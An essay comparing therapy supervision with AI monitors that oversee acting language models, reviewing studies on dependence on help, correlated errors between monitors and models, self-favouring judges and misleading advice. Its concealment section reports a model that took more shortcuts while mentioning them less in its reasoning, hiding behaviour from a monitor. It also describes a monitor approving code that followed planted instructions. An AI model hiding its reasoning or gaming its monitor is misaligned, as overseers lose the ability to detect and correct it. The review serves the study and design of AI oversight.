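Trainee therapists change with experience, so too much help in one session can leave them less able in the next. Most acting models do not change in this way, because their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond, stay fixed during use. Unless the system saves notes, a model starts each new task with no trace of earlier corrections, so it can neither learn from them nor become dependent on help from one task to the next. Both become possible when a developer trains the model on runs in which it received help.

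Robotics researchers have studied this kind of training since at least 2011, when they introduced a method called DAgger. A robot trained only on an expert's demonstrations gets no practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to, so a small error can put it in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. With DAgger, the robot acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and researchers add those answers to the training data.

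Later versions of DAgger addressed when the learner should get help. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which applies the idea to language-model agents, cites several of them. In HG-DAgger, a human expert decides when to take over. LazyDAgger is designed to reduce how often control switches between learner and expert. ThriftyDAgger has a limited budget for help and requests it when a situation is new or risky.

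*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes a teacher's steps into a coding agent's runs and trains the agent on the result. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way did better than representative 8-billion-parameter agents, and the method also beat several other training methods. Corrections can therefore have a lasting effect on a model when it is trained on them, unlike the messages in the experiment by Teo and colleagues, which left the student's weights unchanged.

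Training a model with help can also make it dependent on that help. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, trained two small models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. One existing method, SkillRL, gives the model a library of written advice during practice and normally lets it keep the library afterwards. Shi and colleagues tested SkillRL's models with and without the library and compared them with models that had practiced without advice. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs.

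| Tasks | Model size | Never had advice | SkillRL, with advice | SkillRL, advice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 67.9 | 71.9 | 47.4 |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 71.7 | 91.4 | 84.8 |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 52.8 | 29.1 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 57.6 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

On the household tasks in ALFWorld, the smaller model scored 20 points lower after losing its advice than a model that had never had any. A trainee who had become dependent on a supervisor would show a similar pattern. Some of the gap may come from the unfamiliar prompt, since the model had always trained with advice in it. The larger model lost about 7 points but still scored 13 points higher than the model that never had advice, so it had both learned from the advice and come to rely on it. The smaller model's results on WebShop varied too much between training runs to show a clear effect.

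PATS, the researchers' own method, adjusts the advice as the model improves, using a running average of the model's success on each type of task. It adds advice when success is low, rewrites it to address the remaining failures when success is moderate, and removes what the model no longer needs when success is high. Removing all the advice at the end changed the success rate on ALFWorld by less than 2 points for either model.

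The way advice changed during training mattered more than whether the model received any. After training with PATS, the smaller model completed 80.7% of ALFWorld tasks unaided. It completed 72.9% after training with a version that only ever added advice, about the same as the 73.6% with a version that gave none during reinforcement learning. This fits Montalvo's worry that constant help keeps trainees from becoming independent. But the model could see the advice from the start of each task, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about interruptions. *AutoScaffold* (2026) also reports that training with adjustable hints improved results in tests without them, but leaves open when such training improves what a model can do alone.

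Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that a controller trained with a safety filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter has to correct a command:

training reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)²

A larger α makes the controller try harder to avoid corrections. They add that dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training behind a filter need not limit the controller's eventual performance, as long as the same filter stays in place. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots also train behind a filter that stays in place, so that they learn strategies that avoid needless overrides.

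Training a controller without the filter can also cause trouble, because the controller may later keep attempting the same forbidden action and being stopped, which makes its movements jerky. In the drone tests, a controller trained without the filter followed its path poorly once the researchers added it, while one trained with the filter flew more smoothly. Inexperience with a monitor might likewise explain part of MiniMax's collapse in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, though they did not test this.

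Therapists in training must eventually work alone, but a developer can leave a monitor on for as long as the model is in use. The model's dependence on its monitor then matters only when the monitor fails or does not cover something. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers suggests that developers should plan for such cases, and test a model without its monitor in a safe environment before relying on the two together.

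### Rapport

An interruption in therapy can disturb both the therapist's train of thought and the client's trust. With AI models, an interruption can disturb the acting model's reasoning without affecting the user's trust, because the monitor's message goes to the acting model and the user may never see it.

Messages can disturb the acting model's work, as MiniMax's results show. Vasudev and colleagues also found that larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones. The cause is probably different from the one in therapy. A therapist with an earpiece has to listen to two people at once, whereas a model that reads a warning may take it as evidence that a correct answer was wrong. Shorter messages help therapists because they take less attention, but for a model it may matter more whether the message is specific and true. A developer can also delete a bad message and restart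 from a saved point, while a therapist can't undo damage to a relationship with a client this way.

A guard can damage the user's trust by cutting off an answer that is already on screen. Li and colleagues expected needless stops to annoy people, but their tests did not measure how users felt. The clients in Locke's survey, who knew that a supervisor was watching and why, were mostly comfortable with interruptions by phone. A chatbot user may not know that a guard exists, and could take a sudden stop for a technical fault or an accusation.

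A study of users could test two predictions from therapy. The first is that people will accept a stop more easily if the product has told them beforehand that it may happen. The second is that what the acting model writes after the stop will affect trust more than the stop itself. This would follow if chatbots are similar to therapy, where Moorhouse and Carr found that clients' cooperation was related to the therapist's behavior, not the supervisor's. Researchers could show people the same answer cut off without comment, with a short explanation, or with an offer to help in another way, and measure whether they continue the conversation.

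### Supervisor error

Therapy supervisors usually know more than their trainees, so following their advice is often sensible even when the reason is unclear. But a monitor may know less than the acting model, since developers often choose a small model to save time and money. Sentry showed that a monitor can help without being more capable than the model it watches. A monitor cannot, however, catch a mistake it would make itself.

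Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this problem. Suppose that one model wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and another accepts a share *p*₂. The share that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap when the models tend to fail on the same claims.

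If a working model and its monitor each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims: 4% by chance and 5.8% because their errors are correlated. Using a monitor that differs more from the working model, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers the total to 8.2%. In this example, halving the monitor's error rate while ρ stays at 0.36 helps more, lowering the total from 9.8% to 6.3%.

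The two values of ρ are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who read the judgments of 15 open models from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the internal activity, that share was slightly higher across families. Both models judged fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

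The strongest models share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

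independent judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

A developer who used all three would get much less protection than three independent opinions would provide. Choosing models from different companies did not help much, since frontier models from different companies were about as correlated with one another as three Gemini models were. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more overlap between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so how much the company matters seems to depend on the models and the task.

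Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small judges raised that to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. A weaker monitor may catch some errors that a stronger one would share, but it also makes more mistakes of its own.

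Some errors that models appear to share may come from unclear instructions or disputed labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another type of judge. It lists similar training as a possible cause, along with unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters. When a human label is wrong, two models that both reject it will seem to share a blind spot even though they were right to reject it.

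Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves can pass while sharing many errors.

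Models are also biased when they monitor themselves. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The models rated the same action more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user presented it in a new conversation. In one test, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed planted malicious instructions. A model's ability to tell working code from broken code also fell, from an AUROC of 0.99 to 0.89, when it wrote and rated the code in one response.

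Telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias came mainly from where the code appeared in the conversation. The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. A developer who tests a self-monitor on stored examples from other sources will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works. Moving the action to a new conversation removes this source of bias with little effort. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

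Newer models still tend to favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers with the sources hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked those same answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Because the ranks compared are for the same answer, the gap can't be explained by some models writing better answers. But it could arise without any self-preference, since a model that rates one treatment as best will both recommend it and rank answers that recommend it higher.

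Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference in blind tests where models judged selections instead of written text. This suggests that familiar style or content explains part of the self-preference seen in other tests. Unlike in the tests by Khullar and colleagues, labels mattered. Models gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own, whoever had made them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may favor its own wrong answer only because the question is too hard for it. A fair test compares how often a judge favors its own wrong answers with how often it favors wrong answers from a similar model.

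The remedy depends on the cause. A new conversation can remove a bias that comes from how the developer presents the action, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks.

Therapists can catch some of a supervisor's errors by refusing bad advice, though many find this hard, and models may also struggle to do so. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports on a Google DeepMind benchmark in which researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong suggestions. Its pass rate on a set of tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. The suggestions therefore spoiled nearly half of the tasks it would otherwise have passed, or more if they also helped it pass others. Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

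The wrong advice came from a simulated user, and a model has good reason to follow a user's suggestions. A monitor's message might have less influence, but AgentTether's stronger warnings are written as if they came from the user. Montalvo's distinction between suggestions and directives seems useful here. A developer could label the monitor's advice as coming from another model that may be wrong, and block the action when the acting model must not have a choice.

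### Concealment

Dowdall's review described trainees who hid mistakes because their supervisors could affect their grades and careers. A monitor has similar power over a model when a developer uses its verdicts in training, but not when the model's weights are fixed, because then nothing that happens in one task changes how the model behaves in the next.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, so the pressure is the likely cause.

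A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. Trainees can similarly report fewer mistakes without making fewer, but in a model this does not require shame or a plan to deceive. Training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving the penalized behavior out of the reasoning avoids it just as effectively as stopping the behavior.

Training may lead a model to leave things out of its reasoning even when only the final answer is scored. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports early experiments in simple environments, where penalizing a model for mentioning something in its final answer also removed mentions of it from the reasoning. These results support watching what a model does as well as what it writes. Live supervision of therapists has a similar benefit, because supervisors can see mistakes that trainees would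 leave out of a report.

The drone researchers' remedy for dependence, penalizing corrections, is riskier for language models. It works if the filter reliably catches unsafe commands, because the only way to avoid the penalty is then to fly safely. A language model's monitor misses some harmful actions, so training the model to avoid interruptions could teach it to take those actions. Therapy programs could make it easier for trainees to be honest by having someone other than the supervisor grade them. A developer can do something similar by keeping at least one monitor's verdicts out of training.

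### Is the comparison worth making?

A critic could accept all of these parallels and still find the comparison useless, because experiments on models, not on therapists, showed which lessons held. Therapy trials are small and found little difference between live and delayed supervision, while a developer can run the same task hundreds of times with and without a monitor. Even where the results look alike, the causes often differ. A therapist may do worse after an interruption because it was distracting, and a model may do worse because the warning misled it. Their similar results give no reason to expect them to react alike to another change in supervision.

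Robotics is a closer match to AI oversight than therapy supervision is. Researchers working on DAgger and safety filters had to decide when to correct a learning machine, and developers can use their methods directly. They also discovered, without drawing on therapy, that a learner might depend on its supervisor.

The critic is right that success in therapy should not make anyone more confident in a monitor. The comparison is still useful because it suggests experiments. Robotics offers less guidance on how a user reacts to an interrupted conversation, or on how a supervisor should word advice that may be wrong. Supervisors of therapists have worked on both problems for decades, and their practices can be tested as hypotheses even where the evidence for them is weak.

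Montalvo's distinction would be easy to test. A developer could run the same tasks with the same monitor and advice, changing only whether the message presents the advice as an instruction to follow or a suggestion to consider. If marking advice as a suggestion lowers *d* more than *r*, the distinction is useful for models. If it makes no difference, or causes models to ignore good advice, developers can drop it even if it works for therapists.
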